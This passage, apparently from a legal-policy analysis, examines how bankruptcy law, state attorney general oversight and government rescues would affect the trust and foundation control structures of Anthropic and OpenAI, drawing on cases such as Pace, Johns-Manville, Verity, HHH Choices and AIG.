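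In 2020 a Delaware bankruptcy judge went further than Carey had. Pace Industries needed written consent to file for bankruptcy from a preferred stockholder that was not a creditor. Jones Day's *Delaware Bankruptcy Court Rules That Bankruptcy Blocking Right in Debtor's Corporate Charter* (2020) reports that the judge acknowledged that no earlier case was directly on point. She still said she was "prepared to be the first court" to hold such a veto void (quoted in Mintz 2020). According to Dechert's *Delaware Bankruptcy Court Diverges from Fifth Circuit*, she also concluded that if a company was near insolvency, a shareholder using the veto would owe duties to all its creditors.

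Anthropic's trust resembles EIG in holding a single share with no economic value. But the trust has lent Anthropic nothing, so it would not be using a veto to protect a loan. OpenAI's foundation is closer to the Macquarie subsidiary because it owns a large part of the company. After Pace, these facts might not help either of them preserve a veto in Delaware. That ruling does not bind judges elsewhere, though, and large companies can often choose where to file. A board trying to avoid a veto would probably choose Delaware over Texas, where the Fifth Circuit's decision applies.

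A veto could also expose its holder to lawsuits. *Bankruptcy Fiduciaries* (Hampson, 2025) warns that a "pigheaded refusal to file" could make the holder liable for breach of fiduciary duty. The veto also would not stop creditors from filing an involuntary petition. The power to appoint directors is more useful to a trust or foundation than a veto, because directors can also decide when to file and which buyer to approach first.

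### Who runs the company after filing

In most chapter 11 cases the existing board stays in charge, and lawyers call the company a "debtor in possession". Before 1978, the reorganisation chapter for companies with publicly traded debt replaced their management with an independent trustee. The Senate wanted to keep this rule for any company with at least $5 million of debt and 1,000 security holders, which would have included Anthropic. According to legislative notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 11* (2021), Congress dropped the idea because the old procedure was rigid and slow.

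A bankruptcy filing places the company's assets in an "estate" while the case lasts, and it changes the directors' duties even if they keep their seats. The Supreme Court said in 1985 that directors who stay in charge have essentially the same duties to creditors and shareholders as a bankruptcy trustee would. If Anthropic filed, a director whom its trust had chosen for caution about AI would have to consider how much a cautious decision would cost the lab's lenders.

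Companies often add outside specialists to the board for the length of the case. Hampson notes that scholars have questioned how independent these "bankruptcy directors" are, because they come from a small group that works on one case after another. At OpenAI, only the foundation could appoint them, but a lender could refuse to fund the case until the foundation did so.

A trust or foundation can usually still replace a lab's directors after the lab files for bankruptcy. Johns-Manville, an asbestos manufacturer, filed in 1982 because of injury claims. A committee of its shareholders later tried to force a meeting to elect new directors, hoping they would negotiate a better deal for shareholders. In 1986 a federal appeals court held that shareholders keep this right unless they use it in "clear abuse". The court said that wanting more bargaining power was not clear abuse, but that being willing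 to wreck the reorganisation for a larger share of the company would be. The case returned to the bankruptcy judge, who blocked the meeting again.

Bondholders replaced the board of Marvel, the comic-book company, during its bankruptcy. The group, led by the investor Carl Icahn, had a claim on most of Marvel's stock, and in 1997 a federal court let them use its votes. The new board then fought with Marvel's banks. Before the end of the year, the court appointed a trustee, who took over from the new directors.

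Suppose an Anthropic board in chapter 11 favoured a buyer with poor security, and the trust replaced two of its directors. A judge would have little reason to interfere if the new directors found another buyer at a similar price. But if they wanted to withdraw every model from sale and leave creditors with almost nothing, the creditors would ask the judge to stop them or appoint a bankruptcy trustee. The appeals court in Johns-Manville suggested that shareholders of an insolvent company might lose the right to call a meeting, because they no longer have money at stake. Anthropic's trust never had money at stake, so creditors could make the same argument about it.

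A judge can appoint a trustee because of fraud, incompetence or gross mismanagement, or because it would serve the interests of creditors and others with a stake in the case. Hampson calls the second ground a fairly low bar, although judges more often rely on misconduct. The trustee takes over the business, and the company loses its exclusive right to propose a reorganization plan. If this happened to Anthropic, its trust would still elect most of the board, but the board would no longer control the models.

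### Selling the lab free and clear

A company in chapter 11 can sell its whole business in weeks under section 363. The process usually starts with an agreed offer from one buyer, whose price becomes the minimum for an auction. The judge approves the bidding rules, hears objections to the winning bid and decides whether to authorise the sale.

Courts generally do not require a stockholder vote on a sale in Chapter 11. Delaware law also lets a company carry out a bankruptcy court's orders without further action by its stockholders, so Anthropic's founders could not use their 50.1% to block a sale. A class vote would probably not help either, since Stream TV's founders had one and still eventually lost the company's assets through a bankruptcy sale.

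The trust and the foundation could still object in court, because shareholders have a right to be heard in a chapter 11 case. Either could argue that a buyer was dangerous or the price too low. The judge would also hear from lenders and suppliers, and would focus mostly on value. Courts look for a good business reason to sell before creditors vote on a plan, and for the "highest and best" offer.

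At the auction, a secured lender can also bid the debt it is owed, according to congressional notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. If a lab owed a lender $35 billion secured by its model weights, the lender could bid that amount for them without any cash. A rival that promised to keep the lab's safety committee would need more than $35 billion in cash to outbid the lender.

A free-and-clear sale removes other people's interests in the assets if it meets one of several conditions in Casemine's *11 U.S.C. § 363*, such as the consent of whoever holds the interest. A buyer would not need this rule to avoid being bound by the lab's charter, because the charter binds the corporation and gives nobody an interest in the models. The rule would matter more for a contractual safety promise. If an outside body had a contractual right to enforce outside testing of every new model, the lab could try to reject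 the contract or sell the models free of it. The outside body might be left with a claim for damages, and it would struggle to value its loss in money.

### Could a judge accept less money for the mission?

The law is unsettled on whether a PBC's duty to balance profit with its public benefit survives a bankruptcy filing. Hampson makes the fullest case that it does. The Supreme Court has said that a bankruptcy trustee must "maximize the value of the estate", but it was discussing a liquidation. Hampson argues that in a reorganisation the trustee's main duty is to keep the business going so that everyone can negotiate a plan, which he calls a "duty to clear runway".

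His second argument relies on a federal statute that requires trustees to manage property according to state law, as its owner would have to. If the duties of a PBC's directors are part of that law, a trustee or a board in chapter 11 must follow them too. A lab could then continue slow safety tests during its bankruptcy, even if releasing models sooner would bring in more cash.

Hampson admits that this reading is open to challenge. Courts have held that a neighbouring part of the statute does not cover claims over fiduciary duties, and Congress may have meant only a company's obligations to outsiders, such as taxes. Russell Silberglied, a bankruptcy lawyer, reached the same conclusion as Hampson about PBCs, but no settled body of cases supports it. Hampson had found only one bankruptcy filing by a benefit corporation, Medolac Laboratories, when he first wrote about the problem in *When Benefit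 Corporations File For Bankruptcy, Will Anything Be Different?* (2022), and that case did not raise these issues.

Judges have approved lower bids, though for financial reasons. Charalabos Bakalis owned shares in a small New York bank when he went bankrupt. A competitor offered $11.2 million for the shares on terms that would let it withdraw, and a group that included the bank's managers offered $10.5 million. The judge allowed the trustee to accept the lower offer because it was more certain and would disrupt the bank less. In a later Florida case, a company rejected a bidder that offered $1 million more but had defaulted in a similar auction.

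In the Bakalis case, the lower bid was about 6% below the higher one. The insolvent lab with offers of $80 billion and $65 billion would be asking its creditors to accept about 19% less. Its directors would have a stronger case if they could show that the safety conditions had financial value, perhaps because most of the researchers would resign rather than work for the higher bidder. Otherwise, they would be asking the judge to rely on Hampson's theory and leave creditors with $15 billion less.

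Hampson advises mission-driven companies to explain in their bidding rules how the sale will meet their duties. In a Wyoming case he cites, a party complained that the seller had ignored its plan to keep a plant running, but the party had not asked for credit for the plan before or during the auction. A lab could announce in advance how much weight it would give to security and outside testing. Creditors would then object to the rules before the auction, while the board still had time to change them.

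Creditors could also ask the court to appoint a "benefit committee", which Hampson proposed to represent the company's mission. The company pays the expenses of official committees, so this one could hire its own experts on AI safety. Judges rarely appoint even an official shareholders' committee when shareholders are unlikely to receive anything, and a committee for the public benefit would be new.

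Other scholars are less hopeful about bankruptcy. Dana Brakman Reiser and Steven Dean call it an "especially fraught type of exit" for social enterprises and favour solutions outside court. Schwarcz (2025), in *Bankruptcy's Redistributive Policies*, argues that chapter 11 already favours debtors, mainly because of historical accident and lobbying, and that nobody has shown whether this creates value or simply takes it from creditors. Lenders could similarly complain that a mission discount makes them pay for a public benefit they never agreed to fund.

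Under Hampson's theory, a PBC's duties may affect how its directors run the business and choose a buyer, but he acknowledges that they cannot change the order in which creditors and shareholders are paid.

### How AppHarvest sold its farms

AppHarvest, a PBC, grew fruit and vegetables in four large indoor farms in Kentucky, and its stated aims included providing good jobs in Appalachia. It went public in 2021. In 2022 it sold $14.6 million of produce and made an adjusted loss of $72 million, according to Just Food. Its cash fell from $54.3 million at the end of that year to about $2.1 million when it filed for chapter 11 on 23 July 2023, according to ElevenFlo. Sidley (2023), the law firm that represented it, put its debt and lease obligations at more than $300 million.

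In announcing the filing, AppHarvest (2023) said that the investment firm Equilibrium would lend about $30 million to keep three of its four farms running. Mastronardi Produce, which sold AppHarvest's crops, was to take over the fourth, at Berea, for about $3.8 million. The court approved that transfer three days after the filing.

| Farm | Who took it over |
| --- | --- |
| Berea | Mastronardi |
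| Morehead and Richmond | Equilibrium, which leased both to Mastronardi |
| Somerset | Bosch Berries |

Equilibrium had bought and combined some of AppHarvest's secured bank debt, according to SFNet's *Armory Advises Equilibrium Capital in AppHarvest Bankruptcy* (2023). It then used debt to bid for the Morehead and Richmond farms. Equilibrium was an existing lender, the source of new cash, the opening bidder and the buyer. ElevenFlo's *AppHarvest asset sales and liquidating chapter 11* records that on 14 September, less than eight weeks after AppHarvest filed, the court confirmed a plan to liquidate the company. The plan included broad legal releases for AppHarvest's directors and officers.

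AppHarvest took some account of its purpose in bankruptcy. Its spokesman, Travis Parman, said in The Packer's *AppHarvest seeks to sell its farms in Chapter 11 filing* that the company wanted buyers who could "maximize the value of the operations" and keep most of the jobs. Those aims are fairly compatible for a working greenhouse, because the buyer needs people to grow and pick the crops. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a court would do if the two aims conflicted.

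AppHarvest's bankruptcy suggests that existing lenders and business partners have the advantage in a quick sale. One of its lenders and one of its business partners took over three of its four farms. A bidder with a stronger commitment to local jobs would have needed to find cash and inspect the farms within weeks. The buyers did not have to adopt AppHarvest's purpose, and AppHarvest itself was closing down.

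An AI lab's largest lenders and suppliers would have a similar advantage, and they would already know its technology. But a lab might attract more bidders than AppHarvest did, since several of the world's richest companies want AI models and researchers.

### The reorganisation plan

A lab could also stay in business under a plan that reduces its debts. The lab gets the first chance to propose a plan, and creditors then vote on it in classes, such as secured lenders and unsecured suppliers. A class accepts the plan if those voting in favour hold at least two-thirds of the debt and make up more than half of the creditors who vote.

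A judge can approve a plan over a class's objection if the plan meets the tests in Title 11 of the U.S. Code. At least one class of creditors that the plan leaves worse off must accept it. Everyone who votes against it must get at least as much as they would in a liquidation. The plan must also follow the absolute priority rule, which bars shareholders from keeping any property on account of their shares if a class of unsecured creditors rejects the plan and is not paid in full.

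Suppose a lab owes $35 billion to secured lenders and $50 billion to unsecured creditors. The collateral covers the secured debt, and the lab has no other claims to pay. Whether shareholders keep anything depends on what the reorganised business is worth.

| | Lab worth $60 billion | Lab worth $120 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secured lenders, owed $35 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| Unsecured creditors, owed $50 billion | $25 billion, or 50 cents on the dollar | $50 billion |
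| Shareholders | Nothing | $35 billion |
| Control shares | Creditors can insist on cancelling them | The lab can keep them |

If the lab were worth $60 billion, the plan would probably give the unsecured creditors new stock in place of the $25 billion they are owed, and they would then own the company. If it were worth $120 billion, the lab could pay all its creditors by borrowing against its business or selling new stock. A holder with the OpenAI Foundation's estimated 22.3% of the company would then have a stake worth about $7.8 billion before any dilution, and could keep its right to appoint the board.

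Shareholders recover something only if the lab is worth more than $85 billion, and the bankruptcy case can raise that threshold. If the lab borrowed $10 billion to keep operating and the new lender ranked ahead of the unsecured creditors, the threshold would rise to $95 billion. With that loan, the unsecured creditors would recover only 30 cents on the dollar if the lab were worth $60 billion.

The valuation could therefore decide who controls the lab. Unsecured creditors could gain from a low estimate. If a judge accepted $60 billion and gave them all the stock, but the lab was really worth $120 billion, they would receive shares worth $85 billion for a $50 billion debt. According to Congress's notes on the rule, no senior class should receive more than it is owed, so the foundation could have its own experts argue for a higher figure. Anthropic's trustees could do the same if they could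 pay for experts.

### Could a worthless control share survive?

If a plan left Class T in place, the trust would probably be keeping "property" under the law. The trust's lawyers might argue otherwise because Class T is worth nothing, but the Supreme Court held in *Norwest Bank Worthington v. Ahlers* (1988) that a stake in an insolvent business is property even if it has no present value. The court relied partly on a much older railway case, which had treated control as something of value that creditors were entitled to.

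A control share could still survive if the creditors wanted it to. The absolute priority rule protects only a class that objects, so creditors who had not been paid in full could accept a plan that kept the trust. They might do so if they believed researchers would otherwise leave. They could also create a new control share for the trust that gave it a minority of the board or a right to be consulted, instead of its old majority.

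Founders or a foundation might offer new money for stock in the reorganised company. The Supreme Court limited such offers in 1999 in *203 North LaSalle*, where the owners of an office building had proposed a plan that let only them invest in the reorganised business. The court held that owners could not keep such an exclusive opportunity without considering alternatives. Anthropic's founders would therefore have to let others compete with their offer.

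Even if the lab is valued at $120 billion, bankruptcy law protects a control share less well than ordinary stock. If a class of shareholders objects to a plan, the plan can satisfy the statute by giving them the value of their shares. A judge could decide that a share with no claim on profits is worth nothing. Creditors who are being repaid in full would have little reason to try to cancel the trust's share, but a new investor or impatient stockholders might. They would have to persuade the board to propose the change or wait for the end of the period in which only the company can propose a plan. The judge would also have to find the whole plan fair and equitable, so the trust could still argue that the lab could pay its debts without cancelling the share.

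### New rules on voting

Any plan would also have to satisfy section 1123(a)(6), which requires the reorganised corporation's charter to forbid issuing non-voting stock. The text in Justia's *2015 US Code* (2015) also requires an "appropriate distribution" of voting power among the classes that can vote.

The ban on issuing new non-voting stock could cause trouble for Anthropic, which could no longer issue Class N stock to raise rescue money from Amazon or Google. Because the ban is on new stock, its effect on shares investors already hold is less clear. Tseng, a lawyer at Weil, asks whether a plan can also take votes away from existing stock, and describes the answer from the appeals court that covers California as "yes and no".

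Creditors could use the rule on distributing votes to challenge Anthropic's control shares, arguing that Class T and Class F carry too much power for stock with no claim on profits. Anthropic would reply that investors bought their stock knowing about these arrangements. That reply would be stronger at $120 billion, when the same investors would still own the company, than at $60 billion, when the new owners would be creditors who had never agreed to the arrangements.

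The plan must also name the proposed directors. ABI explains that the company must select them in a way that is consistent with the interests of creditors and shareholders and with public policy. The public policy requirement could help the trust or the foundation, since a judge might see a public interest in careful control of powerful AI. But the judge would have to weigh that against the interests of people who had just lost billions of dollars.

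### Microsoft's right to keep using the models

Microsoft can use OpenAI's technology until 2032, and a bankruptcy would probably not end that right. OpenAI could reject the licence, as it could reject a contract for computing power. In 1985 a court let a bankrupt company end a licensee's rights this way. Three years later, Congress added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code to let licensees of intellectual property keep their rights after a rejection.

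Under that section, Microsoft could treat the licence as terminated and claim damages, or keep its rights for the rest of the term. If it kept them, it would have to keep paying any royalties the licence requires. Cooley's *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor's Bankruptcy* (2009) adds that the licensee can also keep rights under related agreements, such as one for access to source code. But OpenAI would no longer have to perform its side of the contract, so Microsoft might have to maintain and secure the models without OpenAI's help.

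Section 365(n) protects a licensee's rights only to technology that exists when the company files, as Fish & Richardson explain. If OpenAI filed in March 2028 and rejected the licence, Microsoft could keep using a model finished in February until 2032, but it would have no right under the section to one that OpenAI started in April. Because AI models improve quickly, the retained rights could lose much of their value within a year or two.

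A company that bought OpenAI's models in a bankruptcy auction would probably have to share the existing ones with Microsoft, which has a licence to them, and so would bid less. The buyer might ask the judge to let it take the models free of that licence. A New Jersey bankruptcy court refused a similar request in 2014, in a case about the bakery chain Crumbs, because the licensees had not consented to losing their rights. Other courts could disagree, so Microsoft would be wise to object before the sale.

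So even a buyer with excellent safety practices would not have sole control of OpenAI's existing models. Any limits on use in Microsoft's licence should continue, because section 365(n) preserves Microsoft's existing rights without enlarging them. The foundation could not add new limits during the bankruptcy without Microsoft's agreement.

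## State attorneys general and charitable purpose

If OpenAI went bankrupt, lenders, suppliers and Microsoft could defend their own interests. The public, which the OpenAI Foundation exists to benefit, would have to rely on the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general can question what the foundation does with its stock and votes, but they have much less power over the for-profit company that owns the models.

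### Why states supervise charities

A charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors for selling its property too cheaply or abandoning its purpose. State law gives that job to the attorney general. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which the state's Department of Justice identifies as "all of humanity" in OpenAI's case. California's attorney general also supervises out-of-state charities that hold assets in California, so both attorneys general oversee OpenAI's nonprofit, a Delaware corporation based in California.

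This authority covers the foundation's board. Before the recapitalisation, the letter Not For Private Gain (2025) warned both attorneys general that they would have no direct authority over a PBC board that put profit ahead of purpose, unless it committed a crime. The nonprofit still managed the business then, so the states could supervise the business through it. Now they can challenge only the foundation's own decisions, such as whom it appoints, which sales it approves and whether it gives up its control share.

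If the foundation approved the $300 billion merger described earlier, an attorney general could argue in court that its directors had breached their duties. But the attorney general would have no decision by the foundation to challenge if a lender foreclosed on the models instead.

An attorney general must also protect the value of a charity's assets, which could conflict with caution about a buyer. Delaware's review of the recapitalisation considered both safety and whether the nonprofit was getting a fair financial deal. In the merger, an attorney general might object to the buyer's safety record, or might worry that blocking the deal would leave the charity with nothing.

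Voters elect the attorney general in both states, and an elected official might hesitate to block the only rescue of a large employer. The California Attorney General's memorandum mentions thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state's economy, and OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in California.

### What the two states can enforce

OpenAI needed both states to accept its recapitalisation, and each asked for commitments in return.

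| | California's memorandum | Delaware's statement of no objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form | A contract between the attorney general and the nonprofit | A decision not to object, issued after OpenAI made commitments |
| Notice | 21 days before the foundation consents to certain changes | Advance notice of significant changes in governance |
| End date | None, but both sides can agree in writing to end it | None announced |
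| Court for disputes | San Francisco Superior Court | None announced |
| Binds a later buyer | No | No such commitment announced |

The attorney general and the nonprofit are the only parties to California's memorandum, although many of its promises concern what OpenAI Group PBC will do. If the company broke one, California's clearest claim would be against the nonprofit for failing to make it comply. That claim would be of little use once a bankruptcy trustee had taken over the company.

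The 21-day notice rule covers a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in the foundation's Class N rights and a move of either headquarters out of California. It doesn't mention a sale of assets, even though the foundation must approve any sale of material assets. If OpenAI sold its models but kept the corporation, the foundation could argue that it owed California no notice. The attorney general would reply that selling the main business amounts to a change of control.

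California's attorney general might still learn of such a sale early, because senior people from the company must be available to meet the office every quarter, and more often if needed. Members of a foundation committee must be available twice a year.

Even with notice of a deal, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge to stop it. The office can demand information and hire experts at the foundation's expense, but it would have to work quickly. Delaware spent more than a year reviewing the recapitalisation, and a lab with three months of cash could not wait that long.

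The memorandum specifies no penalty for breaking it. However, California agreed not to object to the recapitalisation on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, and the state reserved its other rights. If OpenAI left out something important, the attorney general could argue that the state is still free to object.

If the foundation gave 21 days' notice and then surrendered its Class N share to a rescuer, the memorandum would remain in force, but most of its protections would end because they depend on the share.

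Because the memorandum has no clause binding successors, the attorney general would need new commitments from a buyer. The best time to ask would be during the 21-day period, when a buyer in a hurry might agree to them to avoid a lawsuit.

### The bankruptcy rules for charities

Before 2005, courts disagreed about whether a bankrupt charity had to follow state law when it sold its property. Some allowed sales over an attorney general's objection, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI). ABI's *Health Care Hazards and Eleemosynary Elocutions* describes three provisions that Congress then added.

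| Section of the Bankruptcy Code | When it applies | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 363(d)(1) | A sale by a corporation or trust that is not a "moneyed, business or commercial" one | The sale must follow the state law on transfers by such bodies |
| 541(f) | A transfer by a tax-exempt charity to a buyer that is not one | The transfer must meet the same conditions as it would outside bankruptcy |
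| 1129(a)(16) | A transfer under a chapter 11 plan | The plan must follow the same state law |

The foundation is a tax-exempt charity, so all three would probably apply if it went bankrupt and sold its OpenAI stock. They probably would not apply to OpenAI Group PBC, which sells products and issues stock to investors. The company has the same mission as the foundation, but section 363(d)(1) depends on what kind of corporation the seller is, and a PBC is a business corporation.

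The provisions therefore protect the foundation's shares but not the models. A buyer that wanted the models would deal with the company. Creditors cannot force the foundation into bankruptcy, and it might never file voluntarily. If it did file under chapter 11, a judge could not convert the case into a chapter 7 liquidation without its consent.

### Verity and the hospital conditions

A California hospital case shows how hard it can be to make a state's conditions bind a buyer, even when their text explicitly covers future owners. In 2015 the state's attorney general, Kamala Harris, approved a restructuring of six struggling nonprofit hospitals, which became Verity Health System. She attached conditions to each hospital, including minimum levels of emergency, intensive and cardiac care. The conditions were written to bind "any and all current and future owners".

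Verity filed for chapter 11 in August 2018. Its bankers contacted more than 170 possible buyers for two of its hospitals, O'Connor and St. Louise, but only Santa Clara County bid. The county offered $235 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019), and could withdraw if the court did not free the hospitals from the state's conditions.

Xavier Becerra, by then attorney general, wanted the conditions to continue. Judge Ernest Robles ruled against the state on 26 December 2018, for three reasons set out in *Memorandum of Decision Overruling Objections of the California Attorney General* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California, 2018).

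The first two concerned the state's own conduct. Becerra's office had filed a paper saying that it did "not object to the sale", then told the judge that it objected to a sale without the conditions. Robles held that the state had waived its objection and that it would be unfair to let it change position after the county had relied on the paper.

Robles also held that the conditions were an "interest in property", which a free-and-clear sale can remove if other law permits. California requires the attorney general's consent when a nonprofit hospital is sold to a for-profit company, but the county was a public body with its own duty to care for the poor. The attorney general could not point to a statute that made the conditions binding on the county, and Robles ruled that their wording alone did not bind it.

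Becerra appealed in January 2019 and asked for a delay. Robles refused because a delay would probably reduce the health care available to the public, according to KFF Health News' *California Attorney General And Santa Clara County Face Off*. A federal district judge also refused, and the sale closed on 28 February, before the appeal was over. A lab about to miss its payroll could make a similar argument against delay.

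For-profit buyers were less successful at avoiding the state's conditions. Strategic Global Management agreed to pay $610 million for the other four hospitals. The state approved the sale on conditions that included keeping one of them, St. Francis, open for at least ten years, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The buyer failed to complete the purchase in December 2019, even though the court had found it was obliged to.

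Verity then asked to close St. Vincent, another of the four, and to shut its emergency department within three days, although California law required 90 days' notice. In his *Memorandum of Decision Granting Debtors' Emergency Motion* (2020), Robles allowed the closure because he considered the notice rule binding on a working business but not on one in liquidation. He added that an earlier warning would have driven away staff and suppliers while Verity was still trying to complete the sale. OpenAI could object to a 21-day wait on the same grounds, though notice to an attorney general need not be public.

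In August 2020 Robles ruled against the state again, over the sale of St. Francis to Prime Healthcare for more than $350 million. Verity had challenged three of the state's 21 conditions. The parties settled within days, and the judge withdrew the ruling. Under the *Order Approving Stipulation Resolving Debtors' Emergency Motion* (2020), Prime agreed to spend $9.35 million a year on charity care, and the state kept the right to enforce most of its other conditions. The state made no concession on whether such conditions are an interest in property. California later sued AHMC, which had bought two of Verity's other hospitals, to enforce conditions on that sale.

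California would have less leverage in a sale of OpenAI's models than it had in the Prime and AHMC hospital sales. It could demand conditions from those buyers because a statute required its consent, but that statute covers only health facilities. OpenAI's memorandum also lacks terms like those in the 2015 hospital conditions that were meant to bind future owners.

### When the mission outweighed a higher bid

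Verity concerned what a state can impose on a buyer. In two other cases, the charity's mission affected which buyer won.

United Healthcare System, which ran a children's hospital in New Jersey, chose St. Barnabas as its buyer before going bankrupt. St. Barnabas did not offer the most money, but it was the only bidder that promised to keep the children's hospital open. The bankruptcy court rejected the sale. In 1997 a federal district court reversed that decision, holding that judges should not "mechanically apply" the usual search for the highest offer when the seller is a charity (Ferdinands and Dutson, *When Cash Might Not Be King*). The board had a duty to preserve the hospital's legacy.

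The second case, HHH Choices, concerned a retirement community near New York that was about to run out of money. Its board preferred Bethel, a nonprofit that would keep a care facility on the site. The creditors' committee preferred Focus, a group of investors that offered about $1 million more but would close the care facility and compensate some residents for the loss. Neither bid would repay all the creditors.

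New York's attorney general suggested that no sale could go ahead unless it furthered the charity's mission. In *Bench Decision Regarding Debtor's Sale Motion* (2016), Judge Wiles rejected both that view and the opposite one, that creditors should come first and the mission last. The judge held that New York law required a reasonable balance between the two, without fixed weights, and that a bankruptcy judge could strike that balance without sending the sale to a state court.

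Wiles chose Bethel but refused to simply defer to the board. The directors had not calculated how much creditors would lose or checked whether Bethel could afford to run the community after the sale. A foundation that wanted a court to accept a lower bid from a safer buyer would need evidence on both points.

The financial difference in HHH Choices was small, so the case does not establish how much creditors must give up for a mission. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, a federal court in West Virginia said in 2017 that directors of a bankrupt nonprofit did not have to abandon their mission but must not finance it "on the backs of creditors without their consent".

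Suppose OpenAI's value collapsed and the foundation filed for bankruptcy owing $12 billion in binding grants. One buyer offers $9 billion for all its OpenAI stock, including the control share. Another offers $8.5 billion and promises to keep the safety committee. Grant recipients would receive 75 cents on the dollar from the first offer and about 71 cents from the second. A judge who followed Wiles could choose the second, even though the creditors who would receive less might include medical charities.

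These cases would be much less useful if the company were selling its models, because they concern charities. HHH Choices relied on a New York statute that protects a nonprofit's purposes even when the nonprofit is insolvent. A judge asked to accept a $65 billion offer for a lab's models over an $80 billion one would have to rely on Hampson's less certain theory that a PBC's duties continue in bankruptcy.

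### What Musk's lawsuit left undecided

If neither attorney general acted, a donor might try to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose. Elon Musk, who gave the nonprofit about $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024 for breach of a charitable trust. He asked the court to undo the for-profit conversion and, according to Fortune (2026), to redirect $150 billion to a charitable trust.

OpenAI denied that Musk had any right to sue. One of its lawyers argued that his gifts had no conditions attached, so he "does not have a charitable trust to enforce" (Michigan Public, 2026). Its lawyers also argued that, under California law, someone who was no longer a member, director or officer could not sue over the charity's management (NTD, *Jury Rules Against Elon Musk in His Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

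On 18 May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years, and the jury decided he had known about OpenAI's conduct before August 2021 (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

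Musk's case leaves open whether donors can enforce the foundation's purpose, but it suggests that a private lawsuit would be a poor way to stop a rescue. Musk had the money for a long case and still needed about two years to reach a verdict. A donor challenging a new sale would be less likely to miss the filing deadline, but would have to prove a right to sue and persuade a judge within weeks to halt the deal. An attorney general would not have to prove a right to sue, because state law already gives the office responsibility for the charity.

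### Anthropic has no equivalent supervisor

A non-charitable trust holds Anthropic's control share, so no attorney general would have an automatic right to challenge the trustees on the public's behalf if they accepted a bad sale.

Anthropic began as a for-profit company, so it had no charitable assets to convert and never needed the kind of approval that gave California and Delaware influence over OpenAI. It therefore had no reason to promise a state 21 days' notice of a sale.

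Public officials would still have some general powers. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke a company's charter for abusing its corporate powers, but a lawful sale would be unlikely to qualify, and dissolving the company would not bring back models it had already sold. State consumer protection laws could apply if Anthropic misled customers about its safety practices, but they would not let an official choose the company's buyer.

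Some charities own ordinary Anthropic stock, including the two that gave Dario Amodei authority to vote their shares. A state that supervised one of these charities could ask whether the charity had received a fair price in a sale. The state would then have a reason to support the highest bidder, even if another buyer were safer.

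## Governments as rescuers and as gatekeepers

A state attorney general can object to a rescue but has no money to fund one. The federal government could lend to a lab or buy its stock, and it can also stop a sale that threatens competition or national security. Federal officials could therefore decide both whether a lab survives and who may own it.

### The rescue of AIG

On Friday 12 September 2008, the insurer American International Group (AIG) told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that it urgently needed $13 billion to $18 billion. Over the weekend, that figure rose above $75 billion. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on Monday, and on Tuesday the Federal Reserve offered AIG an $85 billion loan. The loan's terms included a 79.9% equity stake in AIG, according to the Federal Circuit's *Starr International Company v. United States* (2017).

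AIG's directors met the same day. The Treasury Secretary had already told the chief executive, Robert Willumstad, that he would lose his job if the company took the loan. The board accepted the terms, which all but one director thought were better than bankruptcy. AIG's charter already let the board issue preferred stock, so the government could take its stake in that form without a vote of the ordinary shareholders. A trust held the stock for the Treasury's benefit.

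The government later needed common stock to sell. AIG's charter authorised five billion common shares, and about three billion already existed, which left too few for a 79.9% stake. In June 2009 the common shareholders rejected a proposal to authorise more. A wider group of shareholders approved a different proposal, to combine every 20 existing shares into one while keeping the authorised total at five billion. AIG said this would keep its share price above the stock exchange's minimum. The change also left about 4.85 billion shares available to issue, more than the government needed. By the end of 2012 the government had converted its stake and sold it for a gain of at least $17.6 billion.

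Starr International, a large AIG shareholder controlled by the insurer's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued for more than $20 billion. In 2015 a trial court held that the Federal Reserve had no power to take equity in return for the loan, but awarded no damages because the shares would have been worthless without the rescue. Two years later the Federal Circuit threw out the ruling against the government. It held that the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had refused to sue, and did not decide whether taking the equity was legal.

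Investors who challenged a lab's rescue would face the same two problems. They would have to show that they would have been better off without it, and the right to sue might belong to the company, whose board had agreed to the terms.

A rescue on AIG's terms would not automatically give the government control of either lab. At Anthropic, the founders could still outvote a government that owned 79.9% of the Class A stock. At OpenAI, issuing new stock on that scale would cut the foundation's estimated stake from 22.3% to about 4.5%. If the new stock carried a vote on removing directors, the government could reach the required two-thirds by itself, but it still could not appoint directors.

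The government could, however, refuse to lend unless the trust or foundation gave up its control share, just as it made Willumstad's departure a condition of helping AIG. AIG's board had a day to decide, but OpenAI's foundation would have to give California 21 days' notice, so OpenAI might need a smaller loan to cover that period.

The Federal Reserve could not repeat the AIG loan today, because in 2010 Congress limited its emergency lending to programmes open to many borrowers and barred it from lending to insolvent borrowers. The Fed might still support banks and credit markets that had lent heavily to data centres, which would help a lab's creditors without saving the lab. Money for a single lab would probably have to come from Congress or a programme that Congress had already funded.

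### The arrangements with Intel and US Steel

The US government used such a programme to invest in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. It agreed to buy about $8.9 billion of new shares, 433.3 million at $20.47 each, with grant money it had awarded to Intel but not yet paid. Intel described the 9.9% stake as passive, with no board seat and no special right to information. The government must vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. It also received a warrant to buy more shares, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business.

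An Intel-style stake could strengthen a lab's control structure, because the government would usually vote with the directors the trust or foundation chose. If the government bought 9.9% of OpenAI in new shares and voted with the board, removing a director against the foundation's wishes would take about 95% of the other stockholders' votes, instead of 86%. Intel's other shareholders had reason to dislike this effect. TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal* quotes the company's warning that the government's holding "reduces the voting and other governance rights of stockholders".

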